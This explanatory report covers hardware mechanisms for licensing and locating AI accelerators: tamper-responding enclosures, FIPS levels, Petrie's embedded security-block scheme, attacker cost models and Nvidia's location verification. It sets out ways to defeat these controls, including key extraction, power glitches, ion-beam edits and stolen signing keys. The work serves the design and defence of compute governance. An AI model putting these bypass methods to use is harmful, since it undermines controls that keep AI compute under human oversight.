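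If a technician copies a chip's key and sells it, revoking that key also cuts off the chip's rightful owner. Intel's server processors can generate a new identity after a factory reset, which invalidates statements about the old one. A licensed chip could have a similar function, but the authoriser would have to treat the new identity as a new application. Otherwise, owners could reset their chips to escape revocation.

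A method that works on a whole generation of chips is harder to deal with. TEE.fail affects all of Intel's server processors with TDX since the fourth Xeon generation, and it extracted keys from fully updated machines that Intel rated as trustworthy. An authoriser couldn't tell which keys attackers had extracted, so it would have to either keep accepting doubtful statements or cut off everyone who owns a chip from that generation.

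### Which parts of a scheme need a secret in the chip

A chip can check a licence's signature without holding a secret. It can also reject a licence meant for another chip without one, because its own identity is public. It needs a secret device key to prove its location, firmware version or past use, because the authoriser has to know which chip the proof came from.

Careful design can reduce what the chip has to prove. In the version of Petrie's firmware scheme that uses nonces, for example, owners cannot stockpile licences, so the chip doesn't have to prove its past use. But the nonces must be unpredictable. If a chip's random-number generator always returned 4, as in the Google researchers' demonstration on AMD processors, the chip would accept the same licence again and again.

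Proof of the firmware version matters most for chips sold before the scheme began, whose owners have to install the licence check themselves. Tamper-responding enclosures could make device keys harder to extract. So could physically unclonable functions, which derive a key from tiny manufacturing variations instead of storing it. Some designs for licensed chips store no secrets.

Nobody can prove a chip's location remotely without a device key, but an authoriser can check some of the reported locations in person. If 1% of a company's chips were not at their attested locations, an inspector who looked for 300 chips chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

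## Tamper-responding enclosures, from IBM's cryptographic cards to AI accelerators

In the 2025 attacks on server processors, researchers obtained attestation keys by fitting a small circuit board between the memory and its slot. A tamper-responding enclosure should detect an intruder before they get that close, and then erase the keys or disable the device. Banks have relied on such enclosures for decades to protect the keys that secure customers' PINs. The best documented enclosures are on IBM's cryptographic cards, hardware security modules (HSMs) that plug into a server. An AI accelerator would need similar protection, but it runs much hotter than these cards, and an attacker may have thousands of accelerators to practise on.

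### How IBM's cards detect an intruder

The IBM 4758, the leading cryptographic card of the early 2000s, has an aluminium shield around its processor and memory to block radio signals that could reveal the keys. A plastic sheet with four overlapping zigzag conductors surrounds the shield, and a solid block of resin surrounds the sheet. According to Anderson's *Tamper Resistance* (2020), a textbook chapter by a Cambridge researcher whose team spent years attacking the card, the resin and the sheet are chemically similar, so an attacker who cuts into the resin has trouble finding the conductors, let alone connecting a bypass to them. A circuit inside the card continuously monitors the conductors and treats any break as an attack.

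Later IBM cards use a mesh with gaps of at most 0.3 mm between its tracks. According to *Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (Immler, Obermaier and colleagues, 2019), the layout also varies from card to card. An attacker who has mapped the mesh on one card can't simply drill in the same place on the next.

The cards also guard against attacks that begin without breaking the mesh. Below about −20 °C, some memory chips keep their contents for several seconds after losing power, and for minutes at liquid-nitrogen temperature. An attacker could freeze a card, cut its power and then break in to read the memory. Radiation can burn data into memory permanently, so the 4758 also has a radiation sensor, as Tech Monitor reported.

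A newer card, the 4770, pauses in mildly abnormal conditions and erases its secrets in extreme ones. IBM (2023) gives these limits in the card's security policy:

| | Card pauses | Card erases its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Below 0 °C or above 83 °C in operation | Below −38 °C or above 90 °C, or changing too fast |
| 5-volt supply | Below 4.76 V or above 5.89 V | Above 6.28 V |
| Battery | | Below 2.4 V or above 4.2 V |
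| Mesh | | Any penetration |

The card resumes work with its keys intact after a pause, but never starts again after an erasure. Erasure takes less than a millisecond because the card has to erase only a small battery-powered memory. That memory holds the key for decrypting the card's most important long-term private keys, which are stored encrypted in ordinary flash memory. The battery also runs the sensors while the card is unplugged, so the card treats a dead battery as an attack.

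### What the FIPS 140 levels require

FIPS 140 is the US government's standard for cryptographic devices. Its physical requirements for devices like these, in simplified form, are:

| Level | Physical protection |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial-quality parts |
| 2 | Seals or coatings that show signs of tampering |
| 3 | Hard resin, or a strong case that erases the keys when someone opens a cover |
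| 4 | Sensors that detect penetration from any direction and erase the keys, plus protection against abnormal temperature and voltage |

The step from level 3 to level 4 is large because IBM's engineers had proposed six levels, and the government adopted only the first three and the sixth, which became level 4. Anderson says that a Swiss army knife is sometimes enough to defeat a level 3 device, and that many bank buyers probably don't know how big the difference is.

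Meshes vary even among level 4 devices. The 4758 was the first product to reach that level. An HP module that also reached it has a much coarser mesh than IBM's later cards, with tracks 1 mm wide that form a single loop. HP had also certified the module at level 3, and the only difference Immler and colleagues could see between the two versions was that the level 4 one also erases its keys at extreme temperatures. An authoriser that required level 4 could therefore still get the coarser mesh.

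Certificates also expire. NIST's *Certificate #4079*, for IBM's 4769, a level 4 card, is now on a historical list. The stated reason is "sunsetting", not a successful attack.

### Keys taken through the command interface

Anderson's team never found a way to attack the 4758's hardware. But in 2001 two Cambridge researchers, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton, extracted the card's keys using commands that banks used every day. This left the mesh intact and the temperature normal, so no sensor fired.

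The weakness was in the banking software that most customers ran on the card. It released strong keys encrypted under much weaker ones, which the researchers could find by trying the possibilities. According to the University of Cambridge's *Extracting a 3DES key from an IBM 4758*, they could obtain all the software's DES and triple-DES keys, the types that banks then used. They needed about 20 minutes with the card, an insider with permission to use one command, a $995 circuit board and about two days of computing. In *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*, Clayton and Bond describe collecting the data in a single 10-minute session.

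IBM took no action on Bond's first results in November 2000, according to a 2002 talk from the University of Cambridge. A year later IBM called the attack infeasible in realistic systems, and in February 2002 it released corrected software. The level 4 certificate had covered only the hardware.

An enclosure around an accelerator would have the same limitation. FlexHEG's guarantee processor has to accept licences, updates and data from outside, and a mesh can't detect a harmful message. Software flaws could also expose the signing keys in an authoriser's own HSMs. In 2019, researchers found a flaw in an HSM from another maker, Gemalto, that let them install their own firmware and download all the secrets.

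### Seals, meshes and radio sensing

The simplest protection for an accelerator is a tamper-evident seal, backed by the cameras that data centres already have. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting existing seals and similar methods would take two to ten person-years. They note that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated.

Even imperfect seals can expose large-scale tampering. Suppose a company opens 10,000 of its 100,000 chips and reseals them so skilfully that an inspector misses nine out of ten. The inspector could spot tampering on 1% of all the chips, so a random check of 300 has about a 95% chance of exposing the company, as in the earlier example of missing chips. If the company opens only one chip, the chance falls to 0.03%. Seals are therefore a reasonable defence against large-scale unlicensed computing, but a poor one against the theft of data from a single device.

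A tamper-responding enclosure would need sensors that work without an inspector. A conductive mesh could surround one chip, a circuit board or a whole server. The enclosure could also send radio waves through its interior and monitor changes in how they travel. But Petrie and Aarne note that the prototype they cite had detected only metal probes, so it might miss a plastic or ceramic tool. They suggest using several kinds of sensor, each able to trigger the response independently, so that disabling one part doesn't defeat the system.

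### A key derived from the enclosure itself

Most physically unclonable functions (PUFs) derive a key from tiny variations in a chip, but Immler and colleagues built one from a cover that encloses a circuit board and contains a mesh of conductive tracks. At start-up, a circuit under the cover checks the mesh for breaks, then measures the capacitance between the tracks, which differs slightly from one cover to the next. The circuit converts these measurements into a key that decrypts the device's data.

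The same cover never gives exactly the same measurements twice, so the device needs a way to correct them. In a simplified version, the secret is the tens digit of a reading. Suppose the factory reads 48, so the secret digit is 4. Noise could push a later reading to 51 and change the digit, so the factory also stores a correction of −3, which moves the original reading to 45, the middle of the 40s. A later reading of 51 becomes 48, and the digit is still 4. If someone drills through the mesh and the reading rises to 62, the corrected value is 59 and the digit is wrong. An attacker who finds the stored correction learns that the original reading ended in 8, but not its tens digit.

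Immler and colleagues tested 115 covers. They designed the mesh to detect holes at least 0.3 mm wide and aimed for security comparable to FIPS level 3, which is below the level of IBM's cards. But the cover needs no battery, so a device could sit in a warehouse for years without destroying itself. An attacker who damaged the mesh while the power was off would also damage the key.

A PUF isn't enough on its own, however. Petrie and Aarne note that deriving the key may take seconds, so the device also needs faster sensors while it is running. Once derived, the key passes through ordinary circuits, where a probe or laser may be able to read it. Anderson also warns that a change in the manufacturing process can suddenly make a PUF in a chip insecure, because chip factories try to eliminate the variations it relies on.

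The key in a licensed accelerator must also decrypt something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware. But if every chip runs the same firmware, an attacker needs only one decrypted copy to run them all, and Petrie and Aarne point out that a single dishonest employee could leak it. Satellite television companies had a similar problem because their viewing cards often shared one secret key. Anderson says breaking one card could let a pirate sell hundreds of thousands of copies, whereas breaking a bank card exposes only one account. Encrypting tuning data unique to each chip would be safer, provided an attacker couldn't easily measure that data again.

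### Erasing secrets or disabling the chip

Erasing the keys is the right response for a bank's cryptographic card because a thief wants the keys, but someone who steals a licensed accelerator may want its computing power. Checking a licence requires only a public key, so an attacker who has removed the check can keep using the chip after it has erased its secrets. The chip can then run without a licence, even though it can no longer send valid attestations and the authoriser will refuse it new licences.

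To prevent this, the enclosure has to disable the accelerator before the attacker reaches the licence check. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do it:

- Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through critical parts of the chip. This requires no change to the main chip, so a maker could add it to an existing design.
- Antifuses are tiny links that start open and close permanently when a high voltage passes through them. A designer could spread thousands or millions of them through a chip that works only while they are in the right pattern. This would be highly effective, but the maker has to include them from the start.
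- Nanothermite on the chip's surface could burn through it. This is the most experimental option, although Anderson says that some military devices already use thermite to destroy memory chips inside steel cans.

The drawback of disabling a chip by burning its circuits is that a false alarm ruins it permanently. A maker could in principle restore the keys in a device that had only erased them, though IBM's card doesn't allow this.

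### Heat, repairs and false alarms

A Blackwell B200 accelerator produces up to 1,200 watts of heat. If a mesh lies between the chip and its cooler, all of that heat has to pass through it. The temperature difference across such a layer is

power × thickness / (conductivity × area).

If the plastic layer were 0.1 mm thick, with a contact area of 16 cm² and a typical conductivity of 0.2 watts per metre per degree, the temperature difference across it would be 375 °C, which would destroy the chip. A material that conducts heat 100 times better would reduce the difference to about 4 °C, but it would also have to contain a working mesh.

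The alternative is to put the cooler inside the enclosure and let heat out through the wall. For air cooling, Petrie and Aarne suggest a metal foam that lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool, with radio sensors to detect any change in the foam. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside, so that no liquid crosses the boundary.

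Repairs are difficult because a technician who can open the enclosure can also tamper with it. Early HSMs had this weakness, since a maintenance engineer could disable the sensors on one visit and take the keys on the next. Makers then sealed the sensors and keys in a core that nobody could service and left the batteries outside. An accelerator's fans and power supply could also stay outside, but the accelerator itself would be in the sealed part and could not be serviced.

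Accelerators fail often enough for this to matter. Petrie and Aarne cite a Meta training run on 16,000 H100s that was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, with confirmed hardware problems causing 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Not all of these would require opening an enclosure. But if 2% of accelerators need replacing each year and an enclosure holds 72, as an Nvidia NVL72 rack does, there is a 77% chance that at least one will need replacing within a year.

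Spare chips would allow the enclosure to stay closed when some chips fail. An enclosure that needed only 64 of its 72 chips would have about a 97% chance of lasting three years. The spares would add 12.5% to the cost of the chips. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne consider a 5% increase in data-centre costs bearable if regulations require it, and 20% if leaders strongly support the scheme. Spares work less well in a grid like the one Google uses, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between its neighbours.

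False alarms would be affordable if they were rare and independent of each other. If 0.1% of 100,000 chips destroyed themselves by mistake each year, at $30,000 each, the loss would be $3 million. The loss would be far greater if a cooling failure overheated a whole data centre and triggered self-destruction in every chip. IBM's two-stage response would help, because the chips would pause long before they reached the temperature for self-destruction. But a wider gap between the two limits also gives an attacker a wider range of temperatures to work in without triggering self-destruction.

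Transport also causes false alarms. Aircraft holds can reach −40 °C, slightly below the 4770's limit, and Anderson's team has bought cryptographic modules on eBay that no longer worked when they arrived. Makers typically send these modules by priority shipping, in insulated boxes with gel packs. Arming an accelerator's sensors only on arrival would be cheaper, but it would leave the chip unprotected in transit, when a smuggler might have it.

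### How many enclosures an attacker has to open

IBM sorted attackers into clever outsiders, knowledgeable insiders and funded organisations, and designed the 4758 to resist all three. Anderson considers this classification dated, because outsiders can now rent the kind of equipment a funded organisation would have. A machine that cuts and rewires a chip's circuits with a beam of ions rents for about $100 an hour.

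For accelerators, the number of devices an attacker must compromise is at least as important. An attacker may need only one to steal an AI model but needs thousands to evade licences, so an enclosure that occasionally fails can still protect a licensing scheme.

The earlier cost model shows how reliable an attack has to be. Suppose each attempt costs $500 and, as before, development costs $50 million, a locked chip costs $10,000 and an unlocked one costs $30,000. The last column assumes a state that values an unlocked chip at $100,000.

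| Success rate | Cost per unlocked chip | Breaks even at, if a chip is worth $30,000 | Breaks even at, if a chip is worth $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $11,053 | 2,640 chips | 560 chips |
| 50% | $21,000 | 5,560 chips | 630 chips |
| 30% | $35,000 | never | 770 chips |
| 10% | $105,000 | never | never |

At $30,000 per chip, the attack can't be profitable if it succeeds less than 35% of the time. A maker could test for this by hiring experts to attack sample enclosures. If their true success rate were 35% or more, they would fail seven times in a row less than 5% of the time. Ruling out a success rate of 10.5%, which would be enough for the state, takes 28 failures in a row. A determined state may well have better experts than the maker hired, so its success rate could be higher than in the tests.

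The success rate is also likely to rise with practice. An attacker who ruins the first 200 chips may learn enough to open most of the next 10,000, and the cost of those 200 is then part of the cost of developing the attack. A repeatable bypass is much worse than an occasional lucky success because finding a gap that every enclosure shares raises the success rate for the whole production run. IBM varies the mesh from one device to the next, which makes such learning harder.

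A large enclosure can lower the attacker's cost per chip. In the original example, a $25,000 physical edit of each chip could never pay for itself. If the same $25,000 opened an enclosure and unlocked all 72 accelerators inside, the cost would be about $350 per chip. A sealed rack is easier to build and cool than 72 small enclosures, but it has to be much harder to open than any one of them.

### Whether a state could open thousands

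Ansari divides attackers into companies, well-resourced groups outside government, and states. He expects companies to look mostly for software flaws and the non-government groups to make selective physical attacks. He thinks only states could carry out the most advanced physical attacks, and he argues that even these "do not scale".

Petrie and Aarne are less confident. They warn that a state openly breaking a treaty might assign thousands of technical experts to the problem, then set up systematic processes for disabling the protection on many accelerators. They say whether this is feasible depends on the success rate, the supply of equipment, and the time and cost per chip.

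A rough calculation supports their caution. If 100 workbenches can each attempt one chip a day and 30% of attempts succeed, unlocking 10,000 chips would take about 33,300 attempts and 11 months. At the prices in the table, this would cost $400 million including development, well within the $1 billion budget of the clandestine project that Petrie's 2025 design is meant to resist. With a 10% success rate, the cost would rise to $1.1 billion and failed attempts would destroy 90,000 chips. The state would have to obtain 100,000 chips in total, and purchases on that scale would be hard to hide.

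These figures assume that each attempt costs $500 and that each bench processes one chip per day. A well-designed enclosure may make attempts far more expensive and far slower. Petrie and Aarne believe that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, but say the cost of defeating each additional one is hard to estimate. Without that estimate, Ansari's claimed limit on what states can do is still a hope about future designs.

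Ansari's preferred standard is tamper evidence, similar to the safeguards that international inspectors use for nuclear material. It suits cases where a state wants to appear to comply, because the state then has to keep its workshop secret and return its chips with convincing seals. Once a state has expelled the inspectors, broken seals no longer matter to it, and only an enclosure that disables the chip can still hinder it.

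### Research on enclosures that resist states

Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale in 2025 with the highest FIPS rating, all from IBM or Private Machines. Neither company publishes much about its defences. All four devices protect cryptographic modules, which are much easier to cool than AI accelerators. In April 2026, Ansari still classed enclosure-based designs for AI chips as lacking a working prototype.

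Protecting AI models from theft may attract more money than licensing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which ranks possible security projects with help from more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, places a tamper-proof hardware module for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) eighth in importance. The long-term goal is to put a full GPU inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Gekker and colleagues note that the current standard, FIPS 140-3, was not explicitly designed to resist attacks by states, and that someone still has to write specifications for that purpose. They expect development to take between 18 months and four years, the same range that CNAS gave in January 2024.

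A licensing scheme could reuse much of this work, especially the sensors and the cooling. A module for model weights has to be stronger than a licensed chip in one respect, because opening a single module may be enough to steal the model. But the module can protect the weights by erasing them, so its makers have no particular reason to add a way of disabling the GPU, and an authoriser would probably have to ask for one separately.

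A buyer that wants tamper protection would have to ask for it early. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) tells organisations that buy accelerators to include tamper protection in their contracts, and to discuss it with chipmakers before the final design goes to the factory. Antifuses have to be part of that design, whereas a maker could still add capacitors or a sealed server case after the chip is finished.

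## Thousands of licence checks on one chip, with no stored secret

In 2025, Petrie proposed an embedded off-switch with thousands of licence checks placed among the chip's working circuits, instead of a single check protected by an enclosure. Each check, which he calls a security block, controls a small but necessary part of the chip's work. To use the whole chip without licences, an attacker would have to defeat nearly all the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

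### How a security block works

Each block works independently of the others:

1. At power-on, the block's allowance is zero, and it blocks the operation it controls.
2. The block generates a 128-bit random nonce. A controller on the chip collects the nonces from all the blocks, and the owner sends them to the authoriser.
3. The authoriser signs a licence for each nonce, and the controller passes each licence to the right block.
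4. The block checks the licence against its nonce and a public key fixed in its circuits. If the licence is valid, the block increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the operation again.

The operation can be as simple as routing data. In Petrie's smallest example, the block is a switch that sends data left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. If the switch stops, data doesn't reach its destination and the computation fails. The controller needs little protection, because an attacker who takes it over can withhold licences but can't make a block accept a false one.

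The nonces prevent an owner from reusing old licences, so the block doesn't need the one-way fuses that limited the earlier firmware design. Suppose a million chips have 10,000 blocks each, and every block receives two licences a day for five years. The authoriser would issue

10⁴ × 10⁶ × 2 × 1,825 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹³ licences.

There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier licence is about 10⁻²⁵. An owner who kept restarting the chip to get ten million new nonces a second would wait about 30 billion years for the first match.

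This calculation assumes that the nonces are random. If an owner could disturb the power supply so that every block produced the same nonce each time, one old licence would unlock them all. Petrie would combine several sources of randomness in each block to make this attack harder.

### How large a block has to be

Petrie estimates that a block needs about 9,000 logic gates, nearly all of them for checking the signature. At four transistors per gate, that is about 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000. Ten thousand blocks would then use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%.

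The 9,000-gate figure comes from *A Hardware Processor Supporting Elliptic Curve Cryptography for Less than 9 kGEs* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011), which describes a circuit for the main calculation in ECDSA on a 163-bit curve. A complete signature check needs more gates. *Exploring the Design Space of Prime Field vs. Binary Field ECC-Hardware Implementations* (Wenger and Hutter, 2011) gives sizes for the full check. The last row of the table is a rough estimate that assumes only the circuit's data memory has to double, so it is probably a little low.

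| Circuit | Curve, bits | Gates | Share of an H100 for 10,000 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation only | 163 | 8,958 | 0.45% |
| Full ECDSA check | 191 | 16,618 | 0.83% |
| Full ECDSA check | 192 | 15,747 | 0.79% |
| Full ECDSA check, estimated | 384 | 20,000 | 1.0% |

The smaller curves are also too weak. *Recommendations for Discrete Logarithm-based Cryptography* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) puts a curve's strength at about half its length in bits. A 163-bit curve therefore has a strength of about 80 bits, while the weakest curves that NIST still recommends have 112. The NSA's warning of December 2026 is a reason to use 384 bits or more. Even then, the blocks would take up only about 1% of the chip, so Petrie's conclusion that they are affordable still holds.

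The authoriser's workload is a bigger practical problem. Signing 10,000 licences twice a day for each of a million chips would take about 231,000 signatures a second. The authoriser could instead combine all of a chip's nonces into one hash by repeatedly hashing them in pairs, as public logs do, and sign only that hash. That would take about 23 signatures a second. Each block would need the signature and 14 hashes (448 extra bytes) to confirm that its nonce was included.

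### What redundancy costs an attacker

Petrie argues that his design reverses the attacker's usual advantage of having to succeed only once, because an attacker would have to disable every block on the chip. If each block took an hour to disable with an ion-beam machine rented at $100 an hour, unlocking a chip with a single block would cost $100. Unlocking one with 10,000 blocks would cost $1 million and occupy the machine for nearly 14 months.

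In the earlier cost model, a locked chip costs $10,000 and an unlocked one is worth $30,000. The attack would then be profitable only if each edit took less than 72 seconds, even if development were free and no edit failed. For a state that values an unlocked chip at $100,000, the limit is 5.4 minutes.

Failed edits make the attack harder still. If each edit has a 0.1% chance of ruining the chip, the chance of completing all 10,000 is

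0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00005,

or about 1 in 22,000. Petrie would increase the risk of damage by placing a block's security transistors right next to those that do the chip's work. He would also give each block several allowance counters, so that one edit isn't enough to disable it.

He adds that the features of the newest chips are too small for most common ion beams to edit precisely. Small features protect a chip less than the number of edits an attacker must make, because finer beams exist and an attacker may be able to reach the transistors from the back of the chip, without going through its wiring.

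Petrie says in one place that an attacker must defeat every block, and in another that defeating a majority would be enough. The number needed depends on whether the chip can still compute without its locked parts. An accelerator has many similar cores, so an attacker who unlocked a tenth of them might get a tenth of the computing power. Putting some blocks on connections that all the cores share would make unlocking only some cores less useful. An owner might also write software that avoids the blocked operations, so Petrie proposes that auditors check that every path through the chip passes through several blocks.

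Redundancy is less effective against electrical glitches, because one disturbance of the power supply can reach every block at once. A block that accepts a bad licence keeps its allowance, so the attacker can unlock the blocks over many disturbances rather than all at the same moment. If each disturbance had a 1% chance of making any given block accept a bad licence, fewer than one of the 10,000 blocks would still be locked on average after 1,000 disturbances.

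Petrie suggests varying the timing of the checks from block to block and adding glitch detectors that reset a block's allowance when triggered. The detectors seem essential. If each disturbance also had a 50% chance of resetting any unlocked block, only about 2% of the blocks would be unlocked at any time, however long the attacker continued.

### Ansari's objection to the transistor budget

Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors per block "appears tight" once a designer adds glitch detectors and two defences against side channels. A side channel is an unintended signal, such as power consumption or radio emissions, that can reveal what the chip is computing. One defence is to make the calculation take the same time whatever the secret is. The other, masking, mixes secret values with random numbers. Ansari bases this view on smartcards and payment terminals, where such protection has taken considerable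 space and design effort.

He is right about the transistor budget, which is too small even for a full signature check. But a designer can enlarge the blocks or use fewer of them. If protection tripled each block from 80,000 transistors to 240,000, 10,000 blocks would take up 3% of an H100's transistors, and 1,000 would take up 0.3%. Disabling 1,000 blocks at $100 each would still cost $100,000 per chip, more than the attack would be worth even to the state in the example. A thousand well-protected blocks therefore look better than 10,000 weak ones.

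Petrie's main design also doesn't need most of the side-channel protection, because a block that only checks signatures handles a public key, a nonce and a licence, none of which is secret. The block's power consumption might still reveal when it checks a licence, which would help an attacker time a glitch. Designers would defend against that by varying the timing of the check rather than by masking.

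Ansari also worries that the blocks are spread across the whole chip with no protective boundary around them. An enclosure is easier to harden, but all the protection then depends on it. He prefers an enclosed guarantee processor, as in flexHEG, for international verification. A chip could use both approaches, and Petrie lists secure enclosures among his extra defences.

### One signing key for all the blocks

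A thief with the authoriser's signing key doesn't have to defeat any blocks, because they all accept licences signed with it. Besides the shared control and batch keys mentioned earlier, Petrie proposes keeping the signing key in HSMs. But because every licence must match a fresh nonce, the signing service has to be reachable whenever licences need renewal. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore a broken connection or carry new licences in by hand.

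The nonces make a stolen key slightly harder to exploit, because the thief has to answer new requests from every chip or give customers the key itself. This helps only if the block limits how much each licence can add to its allowance. Chandra and colleagues propose such a limit, enforced by the hardware.

The authoriser can't replace a hardwired public key after a theft, and hardwiring also makes it awkward to give each batch of chips its own key. Petrie would store the key in mask ROM, whose contents are part of the pattern the factory prints on every chip. With a million chips in batches of 2,000, the factory would need 500 versions of at least part of that pattern. The factory could instead write the keys into antifuses afterwards, but Petrie avoids this because someone might write the wrong key, by mistake or on purpose.

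Seven authorisers could also divide authority by each controlling a seventh of the blocks, so a thief with one key would unlock too few to run the chip properly. But every authoriser would then have a veto, and losing any one key would eventually stop every chip for good. With the earlier 5% risk of loss per key, the chance of that is 30%. It would be better for each block to store all seven public keys and require signatures from any five. The same circuit could check the signatures one after another, so this would mainly take more memory and time.

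Petrie would also use different signature algorithms in different blocks, including some designed to resist quantum computers. If half the blocks used ECDSA and half used ML-DSA, an attacker who broke ECDSA would still have 5,000 blocks to defeat. Using several designs also limits the damage from a back door in one design, because the other blocks would not contain it. But every type of block has to work for the chip to run, and no update can repair a faulty one. Petrie expects the usual testing of chip designs to keep that risk manageable.

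### Variants that store something in the chip

Petrie sketches three other kinds of block, each of which avoids relying on something that the main design needs.

| Variant | What it avoids | What it stores | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter | Random-number generator | A block number and a count of used licences | Needs one-way memory |
| Shared key | Public-key cryptography | A 256-bit secret key | Attackers can try to extract the key |
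| Secret bits | All cryptography | 10,000 secret bits | Each licence reveals some of them |

The counter block combines its own number with the count to make a nonce that never repeats. Daily licences for five years would take about 2,000 antifuses per block, or 20 million for 10,000 blocks. Burning an antifuse needs a high voltage, probably from a source that several blocks share. If an owner disabled that source, the count might stay the same and an old licence would work again. The block should therefore confirm that the count has changed before it adds to the allowance.

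In return, the authoriser can predict the nonces, so it can sign licences in advance and keep its key offline. The owner can also check that the nonces don't contain hidden data. Random nonces don't allow this check, because nobody can tell random numbers from well-encrypted data. A request with ten thousand random nonces of 16 bytes each carries 160 kilobytes, so 100,000 chips with a back door, each making two requests a day, could send out 32 gigabytes daily. Petrie acknowledges that data centres cut off from the internet may worry about such leaks.

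The shared-key block uses AES and would stay secure if public-key cryptography were broken. Each block has its own key, so extracting one key opens only one block. But the authoriser needs a copy of every key, which comes to 320 gigabytes for a million chips with 10,000 blocks each. A thief who copied that database could license all the chips. These blocks also need masking, which the main design can mostly do without.

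In the third variant, the nonce selects 50 of the block's 10,000 secret bits, and a valid licence must contain their correct values. Petrie assumes about 100 licences over five years, which would reveal up to half of the bits. An owner who had kept the old licences would then have to guess about 25 of the 50 bits in a new licence. That takes 2²⁵ guesses, or about a year at one guess a second.

The estimate is too optimistic if the block issues a new nonce for each attempt, because some nonces will mostly pick bits that the owner already knows. On average, the owner knows half of the bits and guesses half of the rest correctly, so each bit has a three-quarters chance of being right. The chance of getting all 50 right is (3/4)⁵⁰, or about 1 in 1.8 million. With a one-second delay for the nonce and another for checking the licence, the owner would succeed after about 41 days on average. A simple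 remedy is to use 20,000 secret bits. The old licences would then reveal only a quarter of them, and the average time would rise to about 1,000 years.

### Prototypes and simulations

Nobody appears to have built or simulated the full design. The nearest prototype is in Forzani's Princeton undergraduate thesis, *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (2026), which designed a single off-switch and tested its circuit code with two small GPU designs. The switch correctly authenticated commands and rejected repeated ones, took about 1,376 clock cycles per command, and would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area.

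This supports Petrie's claim that the circuits can be small, although Forzani's switch avoids the larger circuits that public-key cryptography needs by storing a secret key. The switch also stops the chip only when it receives a command, so an owner who blocked the command could keep the chip running. The tests did not cover thousands of blocks or physical attacks.

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) object that shutting down a whole chip also stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. The second criticism applies more to the authoriser's signing service than to the blocks themselves. The paper proposes slowing the chip down instead of shutting it off, and simulates this on a model of Nvidia's A100. Cutting one of several memory resources to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%.

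A licensing scheme could use this to slow a chip whose licence has expired, so that mistakes would do less harm. But the effect depends on the task. Reducing the capacity of one shared memory cache greatly slowed a language model while it read its prompt, but hardly affected it while it wrote an answer. An owner could choose work that the limit barely slows, unless the chip restricted several resources at once.

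Ma and Forzani assume that nobody can alter the chip's hardware, so their simulations don't show whether redundancy would stop a determined owner. Whether it would depends on how long it takes to disable a block on a modern chip, how often the attempt ruins the chip, and how reliably the detectors notice glitches. A chipmaker could measure all three on a small test chip with a few hundred blocks before building the design into a whole accelerator.

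## Nvidia's location software and the objection to remote disablement

Nvidia opposes building off-switches into its chips. Its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, reports on accelerators but cannot stop them. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. They will have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

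The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. For comparison, Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The new rule does little about those chips, because whoever has them is unlikely to enrol them.

### What Fleet Intelligence signs

The customer installs an agent, a small program that runs on the server beside the GPUs. It sends Nvidia's cloud service readings such as temperature, power use and errors. Every day, or on request, it also checks each GPU's integrity, in steps that NVIDIA describes in its product announcement:

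1. The agent asks the GPU for measurements of its firmware and settings.
2. The GPU signs them with its device key.
3. Nvidia's attestation service compares them with reference values that Nvidia recorded when it built the firmware.
4. The service returns a pass or a fail, which the customer sees on a dashboard.

Passing attestation is good evidence that a genuine GPU is running unaltered firmware. The announcement doesn't list location among the signed measurements. It also limits attestation to Blackwell GPUs and the newer Vera Rubin generation. The agent can monitor an H100, but its reports on that chip are only as trustworthy as the server's owner.

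The tool infers location from network delays. The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters report from December 2025, quotes an Nvidia official who said the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers would show roughly where a chip is. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the compulsory tool in similar terms. Customers can also give their machines a "compute zone" to help organise their inventory, but according to NVIDIA's *Usage* guide this is an optional label that they can change or erase, so an auditor who suspected them could not rely on it.

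The customer can also remove a machine from the service with a single command, which stops the agent from sending data. Customers can have innocent reasons to do this, such as scrapping a server, so Nvidia would have to ask about each GPU that stopped reporting. It can use commercial pressure to get an answer. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud providers in the region must join the monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out that even if Nvidia found smuggled GPUs in China, it could not use the tool to switch them off.

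### Working out distance from a delay

Ping-based location verification times a chip's signed reply to a challenge. The delay limits how far away the chip can be because no signal travels faster than light, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. If the reply arrives after *t* seconds, then

distance ≤ 300,000 km/s × *t* / 2,

which is 150 km for each millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a reply after 2 milliseconds. The chip must be within 300 km, so it can't be in China, whose nearest province, Hainan, is almost 2,000 km away.

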